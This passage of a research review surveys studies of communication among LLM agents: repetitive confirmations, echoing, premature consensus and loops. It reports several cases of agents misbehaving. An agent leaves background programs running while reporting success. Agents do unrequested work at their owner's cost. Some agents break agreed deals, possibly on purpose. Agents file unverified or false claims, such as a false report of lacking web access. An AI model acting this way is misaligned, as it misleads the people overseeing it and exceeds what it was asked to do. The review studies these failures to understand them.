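| Share only | 79.4 | 69.4 | 37.0 | 65.3 |
| Ask, and share only when asked | 0.9 | 0.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

Agents that shared information only when asked hardly ever repeated themselves. Peng and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a question shows what the asker lacks, whereas an agent that volunteers information has to guess what its partner already knows. The belief-sensitive messaging score from the household experiment was meant to measure how well agents make that guess.

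At each turn, the model proposed four actions, and the verifier chose the first one that was physically possible, consistent with the earlier messages and consistent with what the agent could deduce from its rules. Among agents that could both share and ask for information, this cut redundant messages by about half, from roughly 940 to 470. Many remained, probably because the four proposals were often alike.

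The verifier raised success by 10 to 40 points across all the models and set-ups, but less repetition can't explain all of the gain. The verifier also roughly halved the share of moves that showed a misunderstanding of the rules, from 38.2 to 19.6 per cent, in the share-and-ask version. The least repetitive agents did not win most often, either. With the verifier, agents that could share and ask did better than agents that shared only when asked, despite far more redundancy. As in the household experiment, agents could also succeed without communicating. A version of the model that could not communicate won 85 per cent of games without the verifier, largely by trial and error.

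### Which step repetition harms

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* tests communication for sufficiency (whether messages carry enough information), selection (whether senders pick the right evidence) and utilisation (whether receivers use it).

In the paper's example of insufficient messages, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Each can truthfully say only that there is a 50 per cent chance of a match. Exchanging these estimates reveals nothing, whereas exchanging the names of the connectors settles the question. The information lost by sending probabilities instead of evidence is

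H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the outcome Y, S is what the agents share, P is the set of reported probabilities and U is all the private evidence. In the example, the loss is one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Confirming the estimates adds nothing to P, so two agents could agree on 50 per cent for ever without reducing the loss. In a version with more product details, combining the agents' estimates gave 44 correct answers out of 60, and passing on the details gave 60.

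Repetition is harmful mainly because it affects which facts agents share. In another experiment, one agent held a table of service decisions for 16 or 64 error codes, and the other knew which code mattered. With 64 tokens for messages, sending as much of the table as would fit gave 74 correct answers out of 100. When the agent with the code sent it first, all 100 were correct. When space is this limited, an unneeded row can displace the needed one, and a repeated row would do the same. The number of turns sets a similar limit in a hidden-profile discussion, and agents that agree early can stop looking for new facts before they reach it.

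Repetition could also make models worse at using the facts they receive. When the reading model received a compact version of a 1,024-entry table in full, it answered correctly in only 22 of 25 cases, though it got all 25 right with a larger reasoning budget. Repeated messages lengthen the text a model must search, and they can make a fact look better supported than it is. But accuracy on HiddenBench was high when agents disclosed everything, which suggests that models can often cope with repetition if the facts they need are present.

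This ranking is an inference, because the experiments did not vary repetition. They also used artificial tasks, and software copied the chosen facts into fixed-format messages, which left little room for polite acknowledgements.

### Agreements that did not last

Agents can exchange the right facts, agree on a plan and still not carry it out. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents bought resources such as wood and stone from a common stock. Each agent needed a particular mix for its own projects, which the other could not see. Each could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the stock, neither earned anything. The experiment covered 720 games of four rounds, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

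Agents could send messages without penalty within the limit. In the games with the most conflict between the agents' goals, pairs earned 63 per cent of the best possible joint reward when they could talk and 18 per cent when they could not. Agents still ordered too much in 15.7 per cent of rounds. A language model that labelled the transcripts found an abandoned agreement in 41.7 per cent of these failed rounds, compared with 17.1 per cent of all rounds. Its labels matched human ones only moderately well.

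In some cases, an agent worked out a new order from scratch in its private notes, without mentioning the split it had proposed. In others, an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the agent then ordered whatever earned it more. The second kind could be deliberate cheating, though Yao and colleagues could not fully distinguish that from losing track of the split.

Missing facts don't fully explain these failures. When Yao and colleagues let both agents in one model pairing see each other's projects from the start, excessive orders fell from 12.3 to 8.1 per cent of rounds, but abandoned agreements barely changed, from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent. The pairs had too little working common ground rather than too much confirmation. Yao and colleagues write that agents "over-initiate while under-acknowledging". Another "agreed" would probably not have been enough, since many pairs had already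 agreed. Restating the exact quantities just before ordering might have helped more, even though the partner would have learned nothing new.

### Counting agreement as well as facts

Most of these studies measure which facts a group raises and whether it uses them. Few count repeated confirmations, so they provide much better evidence about the harm of missing information than about the harm of excess agreement. Research on people offers a little guidance. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that groups of three made better decisions when they discussed more unshared information, while the amount of shared information they discussed made no difference. If agents are similar, cutting repetition will help only when something useful replaces it.

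Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three people to choose a job candidate, and counted repeated facts and expressions of agreement. In two thirds of the groups, a language model that did not know which candidate was best summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives, either in private messages or in front of everyone. Private and public facilitation each raised the share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent.

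When the model sent private messages, members repeated shared facts about half as often, after adjusting for how much they wrote and how many facts they covered. When it sent public messages, the drop in repetition was not statistically clear, but members revealed more private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average instead of 1.7. Groups decided equally accurately with either kind of message, so reducing repetition was not the only way to improve decisions.

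Messages agreeing with a choice rose by nearly 60 per cent with both forms. More agreement accompanied better decisions, perhaps because these groups more often found an answer everyone could accept. However, Córdova and colleagues did not distinguish a member's first agreement from later ones, so the increase could include both useful and redundant confirmations.

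## Evidence from labelled transcripts and running systems

Several research groups have sorted large collections of agent transcripts by the kinds of behaviour they contain. None counted confirmation cascades specifically, but most used a similar label, such as repetition or echoing. These collections cover many more tasks and systems than the household experiment, but they are weaker evidence about harm because most of the studies recorded what agents wrote without varying it.

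### Repetition and silence under one label

In a debate between agents, each answers the same question, reads the others' answers and explanations, and then answers again. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran 7,300 group tasks, mostly debates of this kind, on medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. Of the 3,543 tasks that ended with a wrong answer, they labelled the 3,211 that had gone beyond the first round.

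Of the 3,211 transcripts, 456 contained communication failures. The most common kind, "low-signal contribution or non-participation", appeared in 186 transcripts, or 41 per cent of those with a communication failure but only 6 per cent of the total.

The label is too broad to measure repetition because it covers agents that repeat what others have said as well as agents that abstain, send a blank response or answer "unknown". A transcript could therefore get the same label for a confirmation cascade, which has too many messages, as for a blank response, which has too little content.

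There is no good way to subtract the silent agents from the low-signal figures. Outside the programming tasks, about 46 per cent of debates contained at least one "unknown" answer (which includes blank responses), so the low-signal label evidently left out most of these debates. The label was more common in failed runs with seven agents (14.7 per cent) than in the rest (4.4 per cent), but this difference doesn't separate repetition from silence, because a larger group has more agents that could do either.

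GPT-5.4-nano, a small language model, did most of the labelling. As a check, three people annotated each of 200 randomly chosen transcripts. Their choices of detailed labels overlapped by 0.73, where 1 would mean identical sets. The automatic labels scored 0.84 out of 1 against the labels the people finally settled on. But a label that applies to 6 per cent of transcripts would appear in only about 12 of the 200, so these averages are weak evidence of its reliability.

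The debates also differ from free messaging because each agent had to respond in every round, even when it had nothing to add. The format may therefore have produced some of the repetition.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced an older, widely used set of labels in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected 1,642 transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks, mostly on programming and mathematics tasks. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the frequencies are now of historical interest. Step repetition accounted for 15.7 per cent and failure to recognise that a task was complete for 12.4 per cent, apparently of all labelled failures rather than of transcripts.

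Three experts agreed closely when they applied the labels to small batches of transcripts, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. Its kappa against the experts was 0.77, and it found 77 per cent of the failures they had marked.

Step repetition mostly concerns repeated work, such as running the same test twice, so it may not cover two agents that keep confirming that a file is finished. Failing to recognise completion is closer to this problem, because agents that don't detect that a job is finished can go on exchanging messages about it.

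### Repetition in runs that succeeded

As with the coding agents, counts from failed runs need to be compared with counts from successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the labels of Cemri and colleagues to a different set of agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition appeared in 71 per cent of successful runs and 59 per cent of failed ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem.

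Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Communication errors appeared in 34.6 per cent of these, compared with 18.4 per cent of failed debates on the same kinds of task. The difference isn't evidence that poor communication helps, because the two sets were labelled differently. For the successful debates, the labelling model listed any errors it could find without being told the outcome. For the failed ones, it was told that the debate had failed and looked for reasons. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large differences.

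One of those large differences is premature consensus, where agents agree before they have checked the answer. It appeared in 20 per cent of successful debates and 71 per cent of failed ones. However, another part of the same paper casts doubt on this comparison. Pitre and colleagues took 304 debates, pairing one that reached the right answer with one that reached a wrong answer on each question, and had a model label them without showing it the outcomes. The model applied the premature consensus label to 134 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong answers.

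Part of the change could come from the second test's more explicit definition, or from pairing debates by question, which removes differences in difficulty. Still, much of the original gap may come from the information available to the labelling model, because it is easy to call an agreement premature when the group has agreed on a wrong answer. The labels were also less stable than the earlier checks suggest. Two separate rounds of labelling for premature consensus agreed on 81 per cent of debates (a kappa of 0.62).

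A much smaller study, *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (Basu, Kjellberg and colleagues, 2026), followed conversations for far longer. One model acted as a designer, who suggested improvements, and another as a programmer, who wrote code in C. Their only task was to write "a mathematical game of Fibonacci", and a script passed messages between them for up to 10,000 rounds. The team tried 12 pairings of openly available models, such as Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, and two researchers coded the conversations by hand, with a kappa of 0.71.

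Eight of the 12 pairs echoed, meaning they gave repetitive responses. The echoing lasted for 29 rounds in one pair and 9,730 in another. The only pair that wrote a correct program and kept it, two copies of DeepSeek-R1, echoed for 7,655 rounds. None of the four pairs without echoing succeeded. These results give no sign that echoing distinguishes the pairs that failed from the one that succeeded, but 12 pairs on one task are too little evidence to establish that it is harmless.

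Basu and colleagues suggest that repetition may sometimes work as gradual refinement. That seems unlikely for the DeepSeek pair, which had a correct program in the first round. Only about 3 per cent of its turns contained C code that compiled. In most of the other turns, both agents gave instructions for compiling and running the program. Stopping after the first round would have given the same result.

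Three other pairs began with a correct program and then lost it, after 3, 21 and 69 rounds. Two of them showed no echoing, and in most cases the designer moved the conversation to a related topic. The pairs lost their programs because they kept talking, whether or not they repeated themselves. A single reliable confirmation that the program was finished would have preserved all four programs, if software had then ended the conversation.

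The echoing label also did not cover some of the emptiest exchanges. Two copies of Gemma 3 wrote "Goodbye!" and "Farewell!" over their last few rounds, which is close to a confirmation cascade, but the coders gave this a separate label and did not mark the pair as echoing. They put encouraging remarks such as "Let's ride this momentum!" under a third label, for shallow conversation.

Limited memory may explain part of the echoing. Basu and colleagues describe a limit of 4,096 tokens as enough to hold the full history of a conversation, but thousands of messages cannot fit within it. If the limit applied to each agent's context, the agents could no longer have seen most of what they had already written.

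### What agents write when nothing has changed

Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, labelled the content of messages in both successful and failed runs. They gave 4,133 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming to five set-ups, each with three agents and up to three rounds. Running each set-up with two versions of Qwen2.5, a 2024 model, produced 41,330 transcripts.

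Two researchers hand-labelled 400 of the transcripts and settled on five labels. GPT-4o then labelled all 41,330, giving each stretch of text one label. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.88. The table shows how the share of responses containing each label varied across set-ups, subjects and models.

| Label | What it covers | Lowest share (%) | Highest share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | The agent's answer or nearest decision | 46 | 100 |
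| Reasoning | New steps towards the answer | 60 | 100 |
| Verification | A check of the answer or the reasoning | 0 | 44 |
| Reference | Confirming, challenging or building on another agent's response | 0 | 50 |
| Unchanged | A statement that the answer stays the same | 0 | 16 |

"Unchanged" is the closest of the five to a repetitive status report. Chun and Ahmed write that it appeared in under 5 per cent of responses, but their own figures for debates reach 16 per cent. In the set-ups where all three agents revised their answers side by side, it appeared in no more than 0.4 per cent.

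Agents could repeat themselves often and still have a low figure for "unchanged". When the side-by-side agents worked on general-knowledge questions, every response contained an answer. An agent that gave the same answer in three rounds would be labelled "answer" three times and might never be labelled "unchanged". A brief statement that nothing had changed could even have shortened a response, if it replaced a full repetition of the answer.

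The "reference" label has a similar problem because it doesn't separate confirmations from corrections. It applies whenever an agent refers to another agent's response, whether the agent writes "I agree with the previous answer" or points out a mistake in it.

Chun and Ahmed also tried to measure how each kind of content affected accuracy. They replaced all the text under one label with blank markers and ran the agents again. Removing "unchanged" statements seemed to improve accuracy in some set-ups and reduce it in others, with changes of up to 70 percentage points.

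Those changes are too large to be effects of the missing statements. The gain of 70 points would take one set-up from 34.9 to 105.3 per cent accuracy. Another gained 35 points in mathematics, although "unchanged" statements appeared in only 0.05 per cent of its responses, or at most about four, given 869 problems and up to nine responses to each. If the published changes are proportions of the original accuracy instead of percentage points, the first gain is possible, but the second is still far too large. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents benefit from reporting that nothing has changed.

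### Agreement without a check

False confirmation is easier to identify than redundant confirmation, because a reader can check what the agents agreed on against the facts. Under Pitre and colleagues' labels, it falls mostly within "social convergence without verification", which covers agents that agree because others agree, or that treat the agreement itself as evidence. The labelling model applied this label to 1,053 of the 3,211 failed transcripts (33 per cent), more than five times as many as the low-signal label. Because the model had information that these debates had failed, it may also have applied this label too readily.

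Agents' reported confidence supports the same conclusion. It rose by an average of 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. Some of the difference arises because agents in the first group started out less confident, at roughly 79 out of 100 compared with 88. But they finished at 89, close to the 93 of agents that were right, so by the end confidence was a poor guide to whether the group had made a mistake.

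These debates used fairly small or older models. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more recent ones, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. They examined more than 2,500 runs in which each agent represented a different party, such as a buyer or a seller. Each agent had files the others couldn't open, so agents could share information only through messages.

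No agent in these runs was found fetching a document again or going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages another way. When an agent made a false report like this, the others accepted it and no agent tried again. In another run, a lead agent received quotations from websites and filed them with the comment "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", without opening any of the sites itself.

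Software did most of the labelling here too. Shekkizhar and colleagues had people check the labels that mattered most, but they report no agreement figure and acknowledge that they may have missed some failures. They also say that their claims are about which failures occur, not how often. It is therefore too strong to conclude that the agents never checked, but a habit of checking would have been hard to miss in 2,500 runs.

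Some agents used confirmation well. Before filing a contract, they wrote out the terms they were about to submit, "so our two copies reconcile line by line". The partner had already seen these terms during the negotiation, but it could now check them against its own copy while both agents could still correct a mistake. Agents that skipped this step sometimes filed records that did not match.

In 73 of 175 valid agreements, both sides filed the same contract but missed terms that would have made at least one of them better off without hurting the other. Reading back the terms can catch differences between their copies, but it won't reveal a better deal that neither side proposed.

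Shekkizhar and colleagues also describe loops of questions. Some agents kept asking a partner for information after learning that it was unavailable. In teams that grew during the work, these requests sometimes circulated indefinitely and the team never submitted anything. In other runs, a lead agent messaged several partners at once, prompting further messages among them, and submitted its work before they had replied. The software gave the lead agent no way to tell whether a partner was still working or stuck, so a message saying "still working on it" would have been informative.

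### Why the frequencies cannot be added together

It is tempting to combine these studies into one estimate of how repetitive agents are, but their figures don't measure the same thing.

| Study | Closest label | Frequency | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitre and colleagues | Low-signal contribution or non-participation | 6% | Failed runs with more than one round |
| Cemri and colleagues | Step repetition | 15.7% | Apparently, all failures labelled |
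| Chun and Ahmed | Unchanged | 0–16% | Individual responses |
| Basu and colleagues | Echoing | 8 of 12 | Pairs of models |

Khatua and colleagues reported 14.7 per cent for repetition among coding agents. That percentage has a different denominator from the others, and its closeness to the 15.7 per cent for step repetition is a coincidence.

These studies could label the same messages in the invented library exchange differently. In messages 4 to 7, two agents keep confirming that a file is ready. Chun and Ahmed would probably label these messages as references, and Basu and colleagues would probably label them as echoing. Pitre and colleagues might label them as low-signal contribution, but only if the job had failed. Cemri and colleagues might not count them at all, because neither agent repeats a step of the work.

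Studies can also label the same behaviour differently. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that step repetition, as Cemri and colleagues define it, doesn't arise when each agent holds its own context. Some of their own agents repeatedly asked for the same missing information, but they classed this as a failure to use a partner's reply. A reader who compared only the labels would miss this repetition.

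Even with a shared definition, counts of redundant messages would depend on how long the agents ran, since a debate limited to five rounds can't contain 7,655 rounds of echoing. To compare systems, researchers would need to measure a rate, such as redundant messages per hundred messages, in both successful and failed runs. They would also need to report how many opportunities the agents had to reply.

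### Loops in systems that people use

Developers noticed repeated pleasantries soon after they began connecting language models to each other. The 2023 paper that introduced CAMEL, a framework in which two models take on roles and work through a task together, described agents that kept thanking each other or saying goodbye without making progress. Users of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents, saw the same behaviour and called it a "gratitude loop". In 2025, Anthropic reported a related problem in its research system, where early agents had distracted each other with excessive updates.

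These accounts show that the pattern also occurs outside a simulated house. They come from people trying to build working tools, who had to deal with the repetition before the tools were useful. But developers' anecdotes don't include the total number of conversations, so they can't show how common the repetition is, and a loop of farewells is more memorable than a conversation that ended normally. The accounts from 2023 also concern models that are now several generations old.

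*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes one loop much more fully. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make a small group of agents misbehave. The agents ran around the clock on their own virtual machines, with e-mail accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. Two of them, Ash and Flux, used the model Kimi K2.5.

The investigation began when some of the agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut down one of them, Flux. It turned out that a person had been prompting them to continue every few messages. A transcript that looks like a runaway loop may therefore have an outside cause, which is easy to miss when people and agents share a channel.

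Shapira and colleagues then tried to produce a loop on purpose, in four ways:

1. A researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes.
2. A researcher asked Ash to monitor a file that each check would itself alter. Ash started two background programs with no stopping point and reported "Setup Complete!"
3. A researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the conversation after about six minutes.
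4. A researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They were still going after at least nine days.

The fourth attempt is weak evidence that agents fall into loops by themselves, though it is likely to be the one people remember, because each agent had instructions to reply and to ask another question. The third attempt was closer to free messaging, and it ended without help even though one agent was badly confused.

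The nine-day conversation wasn't a pure confirmation cascade either, because its messages had content. Ash and Flux turned it into a project and designed a protocol for coordinating agents. Nobody had asked for one, so the owner was paying for unwanted work. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely, which would have kept the exchange going even if one agent had been slow to answer.

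The loop had used about 60,000 tokens over nine days when Shapira and colleagues wrote their account, or fewer than five tokens a minute. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost 60 cents. If the figure counts only the messages themselves, the full cost was higher, because the agents also had to read them. For example, if two agents exchanged 300 messages of 200 tokens each and both reread the whole history after every message, they would read about 18 million tokens, which would cost $180 at the same price. The agents' software compresses long histories, so the true cost would be below $180.

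A loop between one pair of agents can therefore cost very little. The cost would matter more for a company that runs thousands of agents, or when the messages interrupt other work. The background programs from the second attempt could be more troublesome than the conversation, because they kept running after Ash had reported success and the owner would have had to find them before stopping them.

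In a separate incident, the software kept an agent called Ash talking after it had said it would stop. A researcher pressured Ash over a breach of privacy, and Ash wrote "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times. But Ash could not mute the channel. Each new message from anyone in it ran the model again, and Ash answered each time. The other participants were people, but messages from another agent would have had the same effect.

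The same software handles one kind of repetitive status report better. By default, it runs each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the agent writes a fixed phrase. The software recognises and discards this phrase, so it can't prompt a reply or add to another agent's context.

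## Evidence on causes inside the language model

Software controls when an agent's model runs and what input it receives, but the model writes the unnecessary confirmations. It might do so because it copies text already in its context, because developers have trained it to answer every message, because it increasingly agrees with its partner, or because it loses track of what information its partner has. Researchers have mostly studied these tendencies in single models or in conversations between models and people, so applying the results to pairs of agents requires extrapolation.

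### Copying from the context

A language model writes one token at a time, and everything in its context affects the probability of each possible next token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, give the example of a context that already contains "I love oranges". If the model writes "I love" again, "oranges" is more likely to follow than it was the first time, because the model can copy the earlier sentence.

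They measured this in a model with 750 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on Wikipedia articles. They put up to 100 copies of a sentence into its context and recorded how likely each token was in each copy. A single earlier copy made more than 90 per cent of tokens more likely. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, though the effect was stronger for sentences that had a higher probability before any repetition. If the same holds for agents, stock phrases such as "thanks, confirmed" should be especially prone to repetition. The model can't have learned to repeat sentences from many examples, since people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row.

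In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether the effect persists when the context also says that the repeated action failed. This situation is common because most agent software keeps a failed tool call and its error message in the context. Gumaan used six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Among four possible calls, the share of probability on the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the models always wrote their most likely token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19 per cent of cases on average, up from none. The rate was over 40 per cent for the two smallest models and zero for two of the others.

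When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the software had recorded the call, about 83 per cent of the effect remained. That share came from having the call in the context. Gumaan then varied the record of the failure for two of the models. The table gives the change in the natural logarithm of the probability that the model would write the failed call again. A change of +0.7 doubles the probability, and +3.3 multiplies it by about 27.

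| Change to the record | SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 500 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter error message | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Longer error message with a hint | −0.09 | −0.31 |
| Error message that quotes the failed call | +1.31 | +0.10 |
| The same call has failed twice | +3.06 | +3.61 |
| The same call has failed three times | +3.29 | +4.78 |

Rewording the error made no clear difference. Quoting the call, which put a second copy of it in the context, doubled the chance of a repeat on average, but nearly all of the increase came from the smaller model. The effect was much larger, and appeared in both models, when the call had already failed in two separate turns. That case most closely resembles a series of confirmations, because each copy is in its own message.

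Within each family of models, the larger ones showed a weaker effect. A line fitted to Gumaan's results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which single model is left out, and Gumaan warns against relying on it. Current agents run on models far larger than any in this test, so the effect could be weak or absent in them.

Two agents that read the same messages could feed the effect as follows:

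1. Agent A writes that the file "nineties" is ready, and the software adds the message to both contexts.
2. Agent B confirms this in similar words, so each context now holds two copies.
3. A's next message is more likely to contain the phrase, because A can copy it from its own message or from B's.
4. If A does repeat it, each context holds three copies, and B is more likely to repeat it in turn.

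Each agent writes half of the copies but reads all of them, so the copies would build up faster than if each agent read only its own messages. This is an inference, since neither Xu and colleagues nor Gumaan tested two agents. Both studies also measured repetition of exact wording, whereas agents often paraphrase.

Suppose, for illustration, that a confirmation has a 30 per cent chance of prompting another. If that chance stays constant, ten more confirmations will follow about six times in a million. If each further confirmation doubles the odds of the next, ten more will follow about 5 per cent of the time, even though 70 per cent of exchanges still stop at once. Copying therefore predicts that many exchanges will end promptly and a few will run on for a very long time. Researchers could check logs from real systems for this pattern.

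*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* reports the closest direct test. Two models of 12 and 13 billion parameters answered each other for 25 turns, starting from one of 50 sentences. In 35 of the 50 conversations, they fell into a loop, reproducing each other's last output. Each model read only the other's latest message, so it must have picked up the repetition from its partner. Training in politeness can't explain the loops, because these were base models, trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The result may not hold for agents, which have a task to finish and training in how to answer.

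### The habit of replying

Developers train chat models mostly on conversations in which every message gets an answer. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, note that people also mostly use the models in strict turns. A model that learned to answer every message would reply to a confirmation even if it had nothing to add, and the easiest reply is another confirmation.

Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026), in *When2Speak*, tested whether models can choose to stay silent. They generated 16,000 group conversations, each with two to six human speakers and an AI assistant that seldom needed to speak. At every turn, the model being tested wrote one character to speak or another to stay silent. The table shows how often models spoke when they should have stayed silent, before and after training on these conversations.

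| Model | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.7 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.5 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.7 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 3.6 |

Most models replied too often at first, and larger models were not reliably better. Training largely fixed this, but the models then missed, on average, half of the turns where they should have replied. A further round of training, which rewarded Llama-3.1-8B for replying at the right moments, reduced its missed turns from 52 to 19 per cent, but its unneeded replies rose again, from 4 to 23 per cent.

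Before training, Qwen3-4B spoke almost every time and the closely related Qwen3-8B never spoke. Such a sharp difference suggests that the scores partly reflect how each model handled two unfamiliar symbols. The correct answers are also debatable, because another language model, GPT-4-turbo, wrote the conversations and decided where the assistant would speak. An assistant listening to a group of people is in a different position from an agent whose partner addresses every message to it. Still, the results do show that a model with the option to stay silent can use that option badly.

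*Beyond What to Say* (2026) similarly concludes from several recent studies that models don't learn when to stay silent just by becoming better at language. *DiscussLLM* (2025) describes models trained to write a special token when they should stay quiet, and Eckhaus and colleagues built an agent that decides when to speak as well as what to say. Other designers rely on instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces instructions for agents in group chats to write a fixed phrase that stands for silence if their reply "would just be 'yeah' or 'nice'".

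The habit of replying has limits, since no agent answered the written request that Eichhorn and colleagues left in a shared folder. Agents may be much more likely to reply when the software presents a text as a message addressed to them, as it does in most systems where agents talk to each other.

### Agreement and mirroring

A model may also take on its partner's manner or point of view. Basu and colleagues used the word "echoing" for repetitive responses, but Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, use it for an agent that abandons its assigned role and mirrors its partner. In one of their examples, a customer's agent booking a room begins to talk like the hotel's agent. The hotel's agent doesn't correct it and eventually accepts a package that the customer's agent proposed.

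The study covered more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between agents acting as buyers and sellers of cars, hotel rooms or supplies. GPT-4o judged whether an agent had lost its role and echoed its partner, and agreed with human reviewers on 91 per cent of a sample of 150. The rate of echoing ranged from about 5 to 70 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of sale. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of conversations and GPT-5 in 2 to 10 per cent. GPT-4o echoed in 58 per cent of conversations when it was buying cars but 17 per cent when it was buying supplies. In medical consultations, where the two agents weren't bargaining, most models echoed much less.

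Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8 per cent of conversations, only slightly less than the 37.7 per cent for other models, and the amount of reasoning made no difference. Even with explicit instructions to represent only the customer, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in at least 64 per cent of conversations. The most effective change was a structured reply in which the agent had to state its role before writing its message. This reduced the rate to 9 per cent, but the test included only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Gemini models, which included the worst performer, could not combine the format with their tools, so the 9 per cent rate isn't comparable with the 70 per cent rate.

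Stating the role may work partly because the model copies from its context. If these statements stay in the agent's own history, each one repeats the correct role in its context and makes the role easier to maintain. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

An agent can lose its role without repeating anything, so the echoing rate doesn't measure how often confirmation cascades happen. Echoing matters for confirmation because agents often have different jobs. If B in the library example takes on A's role, it will announce that the file is ready instead of checking it. But echoing began on average between the seventh and eighth turn, which is too late to explain a cascade that starts at the fourth message.

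These agents also had a tool for ending the conversation. They completed a sale in 93 per cent of runs, often in fewer than ten turns. Agents can evidently stop when the task has a clear end and the software lets them leave.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* adds evidence that agreeableness varies between models and can spread from one to another. Pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics, and another language model scored each turn from 0 to 1 for traits such as agreement. Two copies of Nemotron, arguing opposite sides, averaged 0.84 for agreement and 0.03 for rebuttal. Two copies of Grok 4.1 averaged 0.12 and 0.19. Models also praised their partners more when paired with one of the more flattering models, such as GPT-4o mini. Claude Haiku changed little but drew its partners towards its own style.

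The same paper recounts Anthropic's 2025 finding that when copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other, over 90 per cent of conversations moved towards mutual gratitude and then exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied slightly more warmly than the other had. Neither these conversations nor the debates involved joint work or facts known to only one agent. They show how two agents could grow more and more appreciative of each other, but not whether this crowds out useful messages.

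### Too few questions and too many acknowledgements

Research on conversations with people seems to contradict the idea that models confirm too much. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) used recorded conversations in which one person taught, supported or tried to persuade another. GPT-3.5 read each conversation up to a given point and wrote the teacher's, supporter's or persuader's next message. Its messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act, defined here as a follow-up question, a request for clarification or an acknowledgement. In the emotional-support conversations, 12.9 per cent of the human supporters' messages were acknowledgements, compared with 1.1 per cent of the model's.

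A follow-up study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), examined logs of people using chatbots. The models again asked too few questions. They sought clarification in 2 per cent of turns, compared with 6 per cent for users, and users asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did. But this time the models produced too many acknowledgements.

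The two studies counted acknowledgements differently. The 2023 study counted a message only if its sole purpose was to acknowledge, as in "I see". The 2025 study counted a phrase such as "I can help you write a story" even if the story followed. A chat model seldom sends a bare "I see" because it goes straight on to an answer, so it scores low on the 2023 measure and high on the 2025 one.

Training may encourage this combination. After teaching a model to follow instructions, developers usually train it further to give answers that score well in comparisons. The 2023 study applied this step to Mistral 7B, using a public collection of such comparisons. Acknowledgements rose from 12.1 to 19.1 per cent of the model's messages, compared with 12.9 per cent for humans. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0 to 16.0 per cent, compared with 27.9 per cent for humans. The changes are not much larger than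 the margins of error, and in a separate set of Llama models this kind of training reduced grounding acts overall. In the public collection, questions were less common in the preferred answers (13.8 per cent) than in the rejected ones (18.4 per cent).

The 2025 study also tested models on 1,740 opening requests from real users. The models did the right thing in 96 per cent of the cases that needed no question, but they asked the right kind of question in only 2 per cent of the cases that seemed to need one. An only moderately accurate trained predictor chose these cases, so some may not have needed a question. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now.

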